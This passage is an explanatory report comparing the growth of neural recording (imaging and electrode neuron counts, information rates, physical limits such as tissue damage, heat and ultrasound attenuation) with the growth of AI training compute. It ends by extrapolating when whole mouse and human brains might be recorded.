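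Other patterns are slow enough for calcium imaging but too widespread for a few probes to capture. In the recording of 207,030 neurons, Demas and colleagues found cells across the cortex that responded in sequence to the mouse's spontaneous movements. The earliest and latest responses were about 1.7 seconds apart, or eight frames at 4.7 frames per second. They also found neurons more than a millimetre apart whose responses to the same stimulus varied together from trial to trial, which can be detected only by recording the neurons simultaneously.

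Recording a very large number of neurons can also reveal structure that smaller recordings miss. Manley and colleagues asked how many independent patterns of joint activity, or dimensions, they needed to describe the activity of a million mouse neurons. Sixteen patterns connected with the mouse's behaviour accounted for half of the variation. The number of other patterns kept growing as they included more neurons, and many of these had no immediate link to anything the mouse was doing. A researcher with only a thousand neurons could easily conclude that the sixteen patterns accounted for most of the variation.

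Zanichelli and colleagues put fast and slow recordings on one scale by estimating an information rate. For N neurons and an effective sampling rate of f per second, it is

R = N × min(f, 200).

The cap of 200 samples per second for each neuron is a compromise between fast electrodes and slow calcium signals. With this cap, an electrode recording of a thousand neurons counts as 200,000 samples per second, and the million-neuron imaging recording counts as 2.3 million. Imaging's lead shrinks from about a thousandfold by neuron count to about twelvefold by samples per second.

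The size of the remaining lead depends heavily on the cap. With a cap of 1,000, which would count every millisecond separately, the thousand electrode-recorded neurons would score a million, and three thousand such neurons would score higher than the film. Neither cap is obviously right, since most questions about the brain need more than two samples a second but don't need every millisecond. R also doesn't account for the length of the recording or for noise in the samples.

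By this measure, neural recording has improved about a hundredfold since the 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation. Over the 17 years to 2025, that implies a doubling time of

D = 17 / log₂ 100 = 17 / 6.64 ≈ 2.6 years.

The doubling time of 2.6 years assumes a hundredfold gain, which is approximate. A fiftyfold gain would make it 3.0 years, and a 200-fold gain 2.2. In all three cases, the information rate has grown faster than electrode counts and more slowly than imaging counts. For a comparison with computing, 2.6 years is probably the fairest single figure, because it reflects both how many neurons imaging records and how slowly it samples them.

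The same formula gives each nervous system a maximum score, reached by recording every neuron at the full 200 samples per second. The maximum is 60,000 for the worm, about 27 million for a fruit fly's brain and around 13 billion for a mouse's brain. The million-neuron film covers more than 1.5 percent of the mouse's neurons but scores less than 0.02 percent of the mouse's maximum.

### Voltage imaging and the 90 percent test

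Voltage imaging could in principle combine the neuron counts of optical imaging with the speed of an electrode. Zanichelli and colleagues report that voltage imaging recordings have grown since 2008 from hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands, with the largest in larval zebrafish. A recording of 20,000 neurons at 200 frames per second would score 4 million on their measure, more than the million-neuron calcium recording.

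Zebrafish larvae are well suited to voltage imaging. Böhm, Wang and Kawashima (2026), in *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy*, explain that researchers can't insert electrode arrays into such small animals, so voltage imaging is the only practical way to record spikes from many of their neurons at once. The larvae are also transparent, so a light-sheet microscope can shine a thin sheet of laser light through the brain and photograph the entire lit slice, instead of moving a single focus from point to point.

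Faster imaging makes the shortage of light worse because each frame has less time to collect it. At 200 frames per second, each frame lasts 5 milliseconds, about a ninetieth of the time each sweep took in the million-neuron recording. The proteins used to measure voltage also give weaker signals than those used to measure calcium. Voltage recordings so far have been short, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe longer ones as a particular challenge.

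Infobae's *Por primera vez, científicos del MIT logran mapear un cerebro completo* (August 2026) reported that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the neuroscientist Ed Boyden as senior author, had adapted a light-sheet microscope to scan an entire zebrafish brain 200 times a second. That was fast enough to follow individual spikes in single neurons throughout the brain. Earlier work with voltage proteins had mostly covered small groups of cells in one area.

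Scanning an entire brain is easier than recording all of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call a recording "whole-brain" only if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons at the same time. As of their September 2025 review, no recording of any organism had met that standard at single-spike resolution, or even at the slower pace of calcium imaging. The best recordings of larval zebrafish covered about 80 percent of the brain, and those of *C. elegans* covered about half of the worm's 300 neurons. One of the worm studies recorded about 150 neurons in the head at 1.7 frames per second for 16 minutes per animal.

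Urai and colleagues had written four years earlier that whole-brain recordings of single neurons already existed for both animals. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "whole", since Urai and colleagues set no such threshold. Recording 80 percent of the neurons may well be enough to show in general how activity moves through a brain, but anyone building a model to reproduce every cell's behaviour would have to guess the activity of the missing fifth, which is about 20,000 neurons in a zebrafish.

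With the new microscope, speed is no longer an obstacle in the zebrafish. Whether it also passes the 90 percent test depends on how many of the fish's roughly 100,000 neurons make enough of the voltage protein and give a signal clearly above the noise. In a mouse, the test would require recording 57 to 63 million neurons, more than fifty times the largest number anyone has recorded at any speed.

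## Physical limits on recording mammalian and human brains

The number of neurons recorded can't grow exponentially forever, because a brain has a finite number of neurons and living tissue can tolerate only so much hardware, heat and light. In 2013 Adam Marblestone, Bradley Zamft and colleagues, including Kording, worked out what these limits would mean for recording every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. Their paper, *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, presents the results as first approximations, and some of its assumptions are little more than educated guesses.

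Marblestone and colleagues guessed that probes can displace 1 percent of the brain's volume without harming it. No one had established the real threshold, and the experiments they cited in support stayed far below 1 percent. In one, 96 electrodes took up less than 0.1 percent of a rat's brain. They also allowed a temperature rise of 2 °C, which brain tissue can withstand for hours without severe damage. At that limit, a device in a half-gram mouse brain could release about 40 milliwatts of heat. Recording one bit per millisecond (spike or no spike) from each of 75 million neurons would produce 75 gigabits of data per second, which they rounded up to 100.

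Each method runs into a different limit first.

| Method | Main limit in a mouse brain | Size of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wired electrodes | Number of wires, and separating many neurons in one signal | About 7.5 million electrodes at 10 neurons each |
| Imaging with visible light | Scattering | Depth of a few hundred micrometres |
| Two-photon imaging | Heat from the laser | At least 10 watts, against a limit of 0.04 |
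| Implanted chips | Heat from the electronics | About 0.5 watts just to amplify the signals |
| Radio links out of the brain | Data rate | Room for only a few independent channels |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | Movement of water molecules | Detail no finer than about 40 micrometres at ten images per second |

### Electrodes and their wires

The voltage from a spike fades by a factor of about 2.7 every 28 micrometres. An electrode can detect a neuron until its spikes sink into the background noise, which happens at a distance of

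r = 28 µm × ln S,

where S is the ratio of the strongest spikes to the noise. For S = 100, roughly the best that current electrodes achieve, the range is about 130 micrometres. An electrode with a tenth of the noise would still reach only about 190.

If each electrode had a range of 130 micrometres, about 130,000 electrodes could record from every neuron in a mouse brain, but each would pick up around 800 neurons at once. Marblestone and colleagues treated the electrode as a noisy communication channel and calculated that recording the spikes of the more distant half of those neurons to the millisecond would require 400 kilobits per second, while the channel can carry about 40. Perfect compression would reduce the requirement to 20, which barely fits. They took 100 neurons per electrode as a rough ceiling and 10 as an optimistic figure for existing software.

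At 10 neurons per electrode, a mouse brain needs 7.5 million electrodes, each with a wire to the surface. If N wires have radius r and average length ℓ, and the brain has volume V, the 1 percent rule requires

π r² ℓ N < 0.01 V.

Wires 4 millimetres long could then be at most about 0.4 micrometres thick. Chip-making methods can produce such wires, so the paper concludes that volume alone is unlikely to rule out whole-brain recording in a mouse.

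The human brain would be much harder to wire. At 10 neurons per electrode, it would need about 8.6 billion wires in a volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres. If the wires were ten times as long as in the mouse, they could be only about 0.2 micrometres thick. The force needed to buckle a thin rod rises with the fourth power of its thickness and falls with the square of its length, so these wires would buckle under less than a thousandth of the force needed to buckle the mouse wires.

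Probe buckling is already an obstacle in mice. In *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent probes and found that they typically resolve no more than about three neurons per electrode. At that yield, recording all 92,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would take about 30,700 electrodes. If each electrode has its own shank, the shanks can be at most 0.6 micrometres thick. Even at 100 neurons per electrode, the maximum is 3.7 micrometres, and an unsupported probe thinner than about 5 micrometres buckles before it enters the cortex.

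Engineers have two main ways around this. They can put many electrodes on each shank, which allows fewer and thicker shanks, or they can push in soft threads with a stiff wire that they then withdraw. In the review's most promising example, researchers used threads to place 1,024 electrodes in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and isolated 987 neurons, about 1 percent of those present. The insertion destroyed at least 4 percent of the tissue, mostly because of the stiff wires.

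Researchers disagree about whether advanced probes could record most neurons in the cortex. The 2022 review *Multiregion neuronal activity* cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that arrays of such probes may someday do so. Kaszás and colleagues consider this highly unlikely with thousands of rigid shanks, because of the combined damage the shanks would cause.

The evidence on damage comes from much smaller numbers of probes. In one experiment, 32 short shanks placed 400 micrometres apart caused no more inflammation than opening the skull and the membrane beneath it. In another, 16 carbon fibres 7 micrometres thick and 80 micrometres apart left a measurable tissue reaction and stretched the neurons around them. Kaszás and colleagues admit that extrapolating from a few fibres to thousands is difficult. But their pessimism is more plausible because the brain has roughly one capillary for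 every 73 micrometres of tissue, so a dense array is bound to pierce many.

### The butcher number

The butcher number is the number of neurons a probe destroys divided by the number it records simultaneously. Some neurotechnologists credit the term to Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, although Kaszás and colleagues present it as their own. People discussing neurotechnology for AI alignment have quoted values of about 200 for a Utah array, a grid of stiff needles common in human implants, and about 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe.

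Kaszás and colleagues estimated the butcher number for published experiments. They multiplied the volume of tissue that the probe and any insertion tool pass through by the density of neurons, then divided by the number of neurons recorded. For example, a Neuropixels probe in an animal occupied about 0.01 cubic millimetres, which would normally contain 927 neurons. It recorded 200, so its butcher number is 4.6.

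| Probe | Neurons recorded | Neurons destroyed (estimate) | Butcher number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah-type array, human, 96 sites | 80 | 23,040 | 288 |
| Utah-type array, human, 128 sites | 113 | 30,720 | 272 |
| Neuropixels, human | 202 | 1,750 | 8.7 |
| Neuropixels, human, second study | 54 | 350 | 6.5 |
| Neuropixels, animal | 200 | 927 | 4.6 |
| Soft threads with stiff wires, animal, 1,024 sites | 1,355 | 3,154 | 2.3 |
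| Carbon fibres, animal, 32 sites | 37 | 59 | 1.6 |

The quoted values have the right order of magnitude but are somewhat too favorable. The Neuropixels probe in the animal would have had to record about 370 neurons to reach 2.5, almost one for each of its 384 channels. The Utah-type arrays in the review range from 188 to 290.

All these figures are rough. They assume that every neuron in the probe's path dies, and they leave out neurons that die later. Inflammation around rigid probes can eventually kill most neurons within 100 micrometres.

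The butcher number mainly limits the share of a brain that electrodes can record. At 4.6, recording a tenth of the neurons would destroy almost half of the brain. Recording nearly all of them requires a value close to zero, and Kaszás and colleagues set the target below 0.05. The limit on absolute numbers is much looser in a large brain. If a human brain could lose 1 percent of its neurons, or 860 million, electrodes with a butcher number of 8.7 could still record about 100 million. That is about 19 doublings above the 202 neurons in the table. By this calculation, electrode counts could grow for decades before reaching the limit, although no surgeon would accept such a loss in a healthy person.

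Recording more neurons through each wire is one way to reduce the damage. *Electrode pooling can boost the yield of extracellular recordings* (Lee, Ni and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Meister's group, notes that existing silicon arrays "invariably displace more neurons than they record". On one probe, each wire takes up thirty times the volume of a recording site. Yet the wire is mostly idle, since a neuron that fires ten one-millisecond spikes a second uses it only 1 percent of the time.

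Lee and colleagues therefore propose connecting several sites to one wire. The experimenter first records briefly from each site alone to learn its neurons' spike shapes. The sites then share the wire, and software uses the shapes to work out where each spike came from. In a mouse, pooling two banks of sites recovered 184 neurons, compared with an average of 166 from one bank at a time. Simulations with carefully chosen sites gave three to seven times as many neurons per wire. The gain is limited because pooling five sites shrinks each spike to about a fifth of its original size.

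Kaszás and colleagues doubt that any prefabricated probe can record a whole brain. They would prefer to grow the recording device inside the tissue, either by forming conducting fibres there or by implanting engineered neurons whose fibres reach into the cortex and relay signals to the surface. Such neurons have survived in mice, but researchers can't yet control which cells they connect to. Kaszás and colleagues expect understanding the biology well enough will probably take several decades.

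### Light, heat and data

Visible light scatters after 25 to 200 micrometres in brain tissue. The infrared light in two-photon microscopes reaches a little over a millimetre, which is deep enough to image most of a mouse's cortex but not the structures underneath.

Faster recording makes the heat problem much worse. A two-photon microscope has to hit each neuron with at least one laser pulse per frame. Marblestone and colleagues assumed 0.1 nanojoules per pulse and rounded the number of neurons up to 100 million. At a thousand frames per second, the laser would deliver 10 watts, 250 times the heat limit. At 2.2 frames per second, the speed of the million-neuron mouse recording, the same calculation gives only 22 milliwatts.

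Real microscopes use far more than this minimum. The million-neuron experiments used up to eleven times the supposed limit of 40 milliwatts, and the recording lasted well beyond the two or three minutes a mouse brain should take to approach its final temperature. Marblestone and colleagues had warned that the limit was probably too low, because their estimate left out heat that escapes through the brain's surface. An opening in the skull can cool the tissue to a depth of several millimetres. The limit can evidently be exceeded, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds to allow 10 watts.

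Brighter markers such as quantum dots could lower the power required to around 100 milliwatts. These tiny crystals absorb infrared light much more readily than proteins do. Neurons that produced their own light would need no laser and would release only about 0.1 milliwatts of light in total, but each cell would have to use roughly a fifth of its energy supply to glow.

Slow imaging of a mouse's whole cortex looks more feasible. *Multiregion neuronal activity* suggests placing several identical optical systems side by side, each imaging up to a million neurons about twice a second. The imaging trend could therefore continue in mice for some time without coming close to recording every spike.

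Getting the data out is mostly a problem for wireless devices. Transmitters need to be about a wavelength apart to work as independent channels, and a 10-gigahertz radio wave is 3 centimetres long, more than the width of a mouse brain. Infrared light and ultrasound have much shorter wavelengths, so many transmitters could work side by side, but the chips would still need to become 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient. Recording one bit per neuron per millisecond would produce 86 terabits per second for a human brain. Compression could reduce this, since a neuron that fires five times a second produces only about 45 bits of information per second, compared with the 1,000 bits recorded.

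### Who can be recorded

Recording single neurons in a person usually requires a medical reason to open the skull. *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes* (Brown, Okorokova and colleagues, 2026) describes the first human use of the long probe originally made for monkeys. The nine patients were having surgery for epilepsy, tumours or deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses into the brain through implanted electrodes.

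The surgeons chose routes that would add little or no damage. In patients who were having tissue removed, they put the probe into that tissue before cutting it out. In the others, the probe followed the path of the stimulation electrode. The research could take at most 30 minutes per operation, including setup. Patients who were awake repeated short sentences or made simple movements. Those under anaesthetic heard speech in English and Russian, separated by silence. No probe broke and no patient was harmed. The team reached the hippocampus in three cases. The older probe, only a centimetre long, couldn't reach such deep structures unless surgeons first removed the cortex above them.

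The other main group is people with paralysis who receive long-term implants to speak through a computer or control a device. The implants can record for years, but surgeons place them where they will help the patient, typically in areas that control movement or speech. Researchers can't freely choose which brain region to record in either group.

Recordings from people are also small. The largest in Kaszás and colleagues' comparison contains 202 neurons, recorded with a Neuropixels probe with 384 active channels, although elsewhere in the same review they give a figure of up to 100 neurons per probe for surgical recordings. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues still wrote that the best methods record "potentially hundreds of neurons" from the human brain.

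Implant makers usually report how many electrodes or channels a device has, which differs from the number of neurons it records because some electrodes detect none and others detect several. Neuralink's device, which surgeons first placed in a person in 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* (2026) reports that the average number of neurons per electrode remains relatively low even on modern probes. In Kaszás and colleagues' table, human recordings yield between 0.14 and 1.28 neurons per site. A system of soft threads with 3,072 channels recorded an average of 1,401 neurons in animals, or 0.46 per channel. At that rate, Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes would record about 470 neurons if all of them worked.

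Calcium imaging, which produced the fastest growth in animal recordings, is hardly an option in people because it normally requires altering the neurons' genes and opening the skull. Researchers can do this in a laboratory mouse, but it is very hard to justify in a healthy person. Even if it were done, the light reaches only one or two millimetres deep, so imaging would show only the outer layers of the brain.

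The largest mouse recording therefore has about 5,300 times as many neurons as the largest human one in the review. This gap should widen if the number of neurons imaged in animals keeps doubling every 1.6 years while human recording depends on electrodes. Human recordings could still close some of the gap with electrode recordings in animals as surgeons adopt existing probes. *Optimal inter-electrode distances* predicts that dense implants with many channels will reach clinical use within years.

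AI systems should respect human values, but the best neural data come from mice and fish. Researchers can study human values directly in a few hundred neurons at a time, in places doctors have chosen, or infer them from animals. Inference from animals is most convincing for mechanisms that mammals share, such as learning from reward, where a small human recording can test a prediction from a larger recording in animals. It is much weaker for values that people form through language and argument. Brown and colleagues cite human Neuropixels studies of speech and language, for which mice are a poor substitute.

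### Ultrasound and other routes without electrodes

Functional MRI can scan an entire human brain without surgery. It detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by one or two seconds, and it usually resolves details about a millimetre across. An average cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 67,000 neurons, so each measurement combines the activity of many thousands of them.

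The movement of water molecules limits how much detail better scanners can capture. Water molecules drift about 37 micrometres in a tenth of a second, and neurons in mouse cortex are about 22 micrometres apart, so a measurement lasting that long would blur neighbouring neurons together. Marblestone and colleagues also point out that approaching this limit would require a new contrast agent that responds to neural activity itself, because blood flow responds too slowly and over too wide an area.

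Ultrasound can also follow changes in blood flow, with finer detail. At 10 megahertz its wavelength in the brain is about 150 micrometres, which roughly sets the smallest detail it can show. A cube that wide contains around 225 neurons on average, so ultrasound is far from recording single neurons, but the cube is about 300 times smaller than a cubic millimetre.

The skull is the main obstacle to recording brain activity with ultrasound. Bone weakens ultrasound by about 22 decibels per centimetre for every megahertz, so half a centimetre of bone reduces a 10-megahertz signal by 110 decibels, to one hundred-billionth of its power. At 1 megahertz, about 8 percent of the power gets through, but the wavelength grows to 1.5 millimetres and the resolution advantage over MRI disappears. Researchers made early functional recordings in adults during brain surgery and through a skull implant that lets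 ultrasound pass. The method doesn't require wires in the brain or altered genes, but at its finest resolution it requires surgery in most adults.

Imaging individual neurons with ultrasound would take a frequency of about 100 megahertz, which gives a resolution near 15 micrometres. At that frequency, brain tissue alone weakens the sound 100,000-fold per centimetre. Marblestone and colleagues saw more promise in using lower frequencies to power tiny sensors inside the brain and carry their data out. At 10 megahertz, the signal loses only about two-thirds of its power per centimetre of brain, but this approach still requires implanting the sensors.

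## AI training compute and the size of the gap

On 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over that period, the compute used to train the five largest models at any given time has grown about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at this rate. In 5.7 years, the number of recorded neurons would grow about twofold if it doubled every 5.2 years, or about twelvefold if it doubled every 1.6 years.

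Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold a year, which means compute doubles every 4.6 to 6.0 months. Compounded over five years, the low rate would multiply compute by about 1,000 and the high rate by about 7,800.

### How the growth rate has changed

Training compute grew more slowly before 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train 123 milestone AI systems. From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to Moore's law. After 2010, when researchers took up deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), it doubled about every six months. The earlier figure is less certain, with an interval of 17 to 29 months, because it comes from only 19 systems.

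From late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute of their contemporaries, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Sevilla and colleagues fitted 16 such models separately and found slower growth, with compute doubling every 9.9 months. They acknowledged that the apparent slowdown might be noise and that they had sorted the models into two groups partly by intuition.

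Earlier estimates differed even more. Two researchers at OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, based on data from 15 systems. Another analyst estimated a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and the assumption that all the systems followed one trend.

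In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the hand-sorted group with a simpler rule that counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Language models had started small, and their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017. Growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. The current doubling time of 5.2 months describes growth since then.

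The table converts Epoch AI's annual growth rates from 2024 into doubling times.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale systems | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest of any kind | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.0 |
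| Epoch AI, 2024 | The same, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 |

Most estimates of the doubling time of AI training compute after 2010 fall between five and six months, but they depend on which models are counted. For example, including the two AlphaGo programs lowers estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

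Epoch AI also tested the trend by projecting from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in May 2020. By March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, fourfold annual growth would give 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold growth 3 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The same check can be applied to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,600 times GPT-3's total after 5.1 years, or about 4.2-fold growth a year, so training compute for the largest known models has grown slightly more slowly than the headline rate.

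### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI measured how fast each factor has grown since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 16 |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 20 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 24 |

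The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, a little less than the 4.2-fold growth Epoch AI found for total compute in the same data, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. About two-fifths of the growth comes from using more chips and a third from longer runs.

The speed of a single chip therefore doubles about every two years, more slowly than the number of neurons recorded in imaging studies. Training compute grows faster than neuron counts because developers also buy more chips and run them for longer. Neuroscientists have much less room to scale up in these ways, because each extra probe displaces tissue in the same small brain and a stronger laser heats it. Recording for longer yields more data but doesn't increase the number of neurons recorded simultaneously.

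Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth observed. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better value for money for the other quarter.

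### What may slow compute growth

Training runs can't keep getting longer at the present rate. A developer who plans to release a model on a certain date can start training now or wait for better chips and methods. Suppose the same budget buys useful computation at a rate that grows continuously by g a year. A run of length T has to start T years before the release, with the chips and methods of that time, so the useful compute it delivers is proportional to

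T × e^(−gT).

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make compute three times as effective each year and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's analysis gives the same result, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The length of training runs for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach the limit on length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If everything else continued unchanged, growth in compute would then slow from 5-fold to 5/1.4 = 3.6-fold a year, which means doubling every 6.5 months. Developers could instead make up the difference by adding chips faster.

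Cost is a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a comparable frontier run in 2030 would cost more than $260 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that industry spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

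Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20 percent, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than chip production.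 To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Epoch AI's publications differ in tone on how long growth can last. Its dashboard says current trends appear set to continue through 2030, while its May 2026 article argues that compute scaling is unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The two are easier to reconcile if growth slows gradually, and the article doesn't predict a sudden stop, since even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

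Training compute would still grow faster than neural recording if it slowed to the present pace of chip supply. It would then grow about 100-fold over five years instead of 3,100-fold. A doubling time of 7.4 years for neural recording would be about ten times that of compute, and a doubling time of 1.6 years would be about twice that of compute.

### How well outsiders know the compute of 2026 models

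The most recent part of the compute trend is also the least certain, because the leading developers rarely publish how they train their models. Outsiders use three methods to estimate training compute:

1. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) and by six, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
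2. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the length of the run and the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. When a developer doesn't name its chips, Epoch AI may assume a type from the company and the year.
3. If they know neither, they compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

Epoch AI tested the third method on models with known compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer and so may score higher for the same training compute. Many of the leading models since late 2024 are reasoning models.

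In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It labelled ten of these entries speculative, and eight of those had no numerical estimate. In May 2026, it still had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The 5.2-month doubling time is therefore well supported up to about early 2025, but for 2026 it is closer to an extrapolation.

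In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It used only slightly more compute than Grok 3, which had taken about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025. At fivefold annual growth, compute would have increased almost thirteenfold in the nineteen months between those dates. Either developers have trained much larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate, or the compute used in the largest run has grown more slowly than the trend.

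Data on computing capacity make it plausible that training compute has grown without being disclosed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the computing power available to OpenAI rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling roughly every six months. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But capacity is only indirect evidence about training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to run finished models for customers, and a large part of the other half probably went to experiments.

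Developers may also choose to train a smaller model. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developers had been using about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, as for post-training, which shapes its behaviour afterwards. Around September 2024, new post-training techniques made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI apparently applied them to a smaller model because doing so at full scale would have taken too long.

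As a result, the best models were often not the largest. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the trend for the largest models implies 56-fold growth over that period. Epoch AI expected the difference to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, further growth would require a much larger total budget.

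What counts as "training compute" is sometimes unclear. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include the compute that went into the large one. Estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 300. The comparison with GPT-3 implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰. The larger figure probably includes the games that the program played against itself to produce training data.

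Errors in individual estimates still have little effect on a comparison of growth rates. When training compute grows fivefold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five misplaces a model by one year, and the average error, a factor of 2.2, misplaces it by about six months. With a doubling time of 7.4 years, the same 2.2-fold error in a neuron count equals more than eight years of growth.

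### The rates side by side

| Quantity | Doubling time | Compared with 5.2 months | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5.2 months | 1 | 3,100-fold |
| AI chip supply | 9 months | 1.7 times as long | about 100-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 3.7 | 8.7-fold |
| Information rate of neural recordings | 2.6 years | 6 | 3.8-fold |
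| Neurons recorded with electrodes, since 1990 | 5.2 years | 12 | 1.9-fold |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 1950s to 2011 | 7.4 years | 17 | 1.6-fold |

The best-known ratio, seventeen to one, compares six recent years of compute with five or six decades of neural recording. Over roughly the same decades, compute doubled every 21.3 months according to Sevilla and colleagues, so the ratio was about four to one. It has grown mainly because compute began growing much faster after 2010. Fairer ratios for recent growth are twelve to one for electrodes and 3.7 to one for imaging. Measured by information rate, which counts both neurons and how often each is sampled, the ratio is six to one.

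### How long it would take to record a whole brain

The growth formula N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D) also gives the time needed to reach a target. If N* is the number of neurons someone wants to record and N₀ the number recorded today, setting N(t) equal to N* and taking logarithms gives

t = D × log₂(N*/N₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and D is the time each one takes. The table applies the formula to whole brains of 70 million neurons (mouse) and 86 billion (human), starting in 2026. Electrode recordings start from 3,000 neurons, roughly the number expected from the trend since 1990. Imaging starts from the record of about one million neurons, which is generous because typical studies record far fewer.

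| Method and doubling time | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 7.4 years | 107 years (2133) | 183 years (2209) |
| Electrodes, 5.2 years | 75 years (2101) | 129 years (2155) |
| Electrodes, 3.6 years | 52 years (2078) | 89 years (2115) |
| Electrodes, 2 years | 29 years (2055) | 50 years (2076) |
| Imaging, 2.3 years | 14 years (2040) | 38 years (2064) |
| Imaging, 1.6 years | 10 years (2036) | 26 years (2052) |

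The two-year row is for the case where a concerted effort brings electrodes to the pace of Moore's law, as Mineault and colleagues hope. The 2.3-year row uses the imaging record's growth rate between 2013 and 2021.

These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that growth continues unchanged until every neuron is recorded, despite the limits on heat, light and tissue damage. The imaging dates for the human brain are the least realistic, because calcium imaging is hardly an option in people. Even in mice, the imaging record has barely increased since 2021.

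A target that includes timing is further away. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at 200 samples per second each would produce 14 billion samples per second. The million-neuron film of 2021 reached 2.3 million samples per second, which left 12.6 doublings to go. If the rate keeps doubling every 2.6 years, it would reach the level needed for a mouse brain in about 2054 and for a human brain in about 2081.

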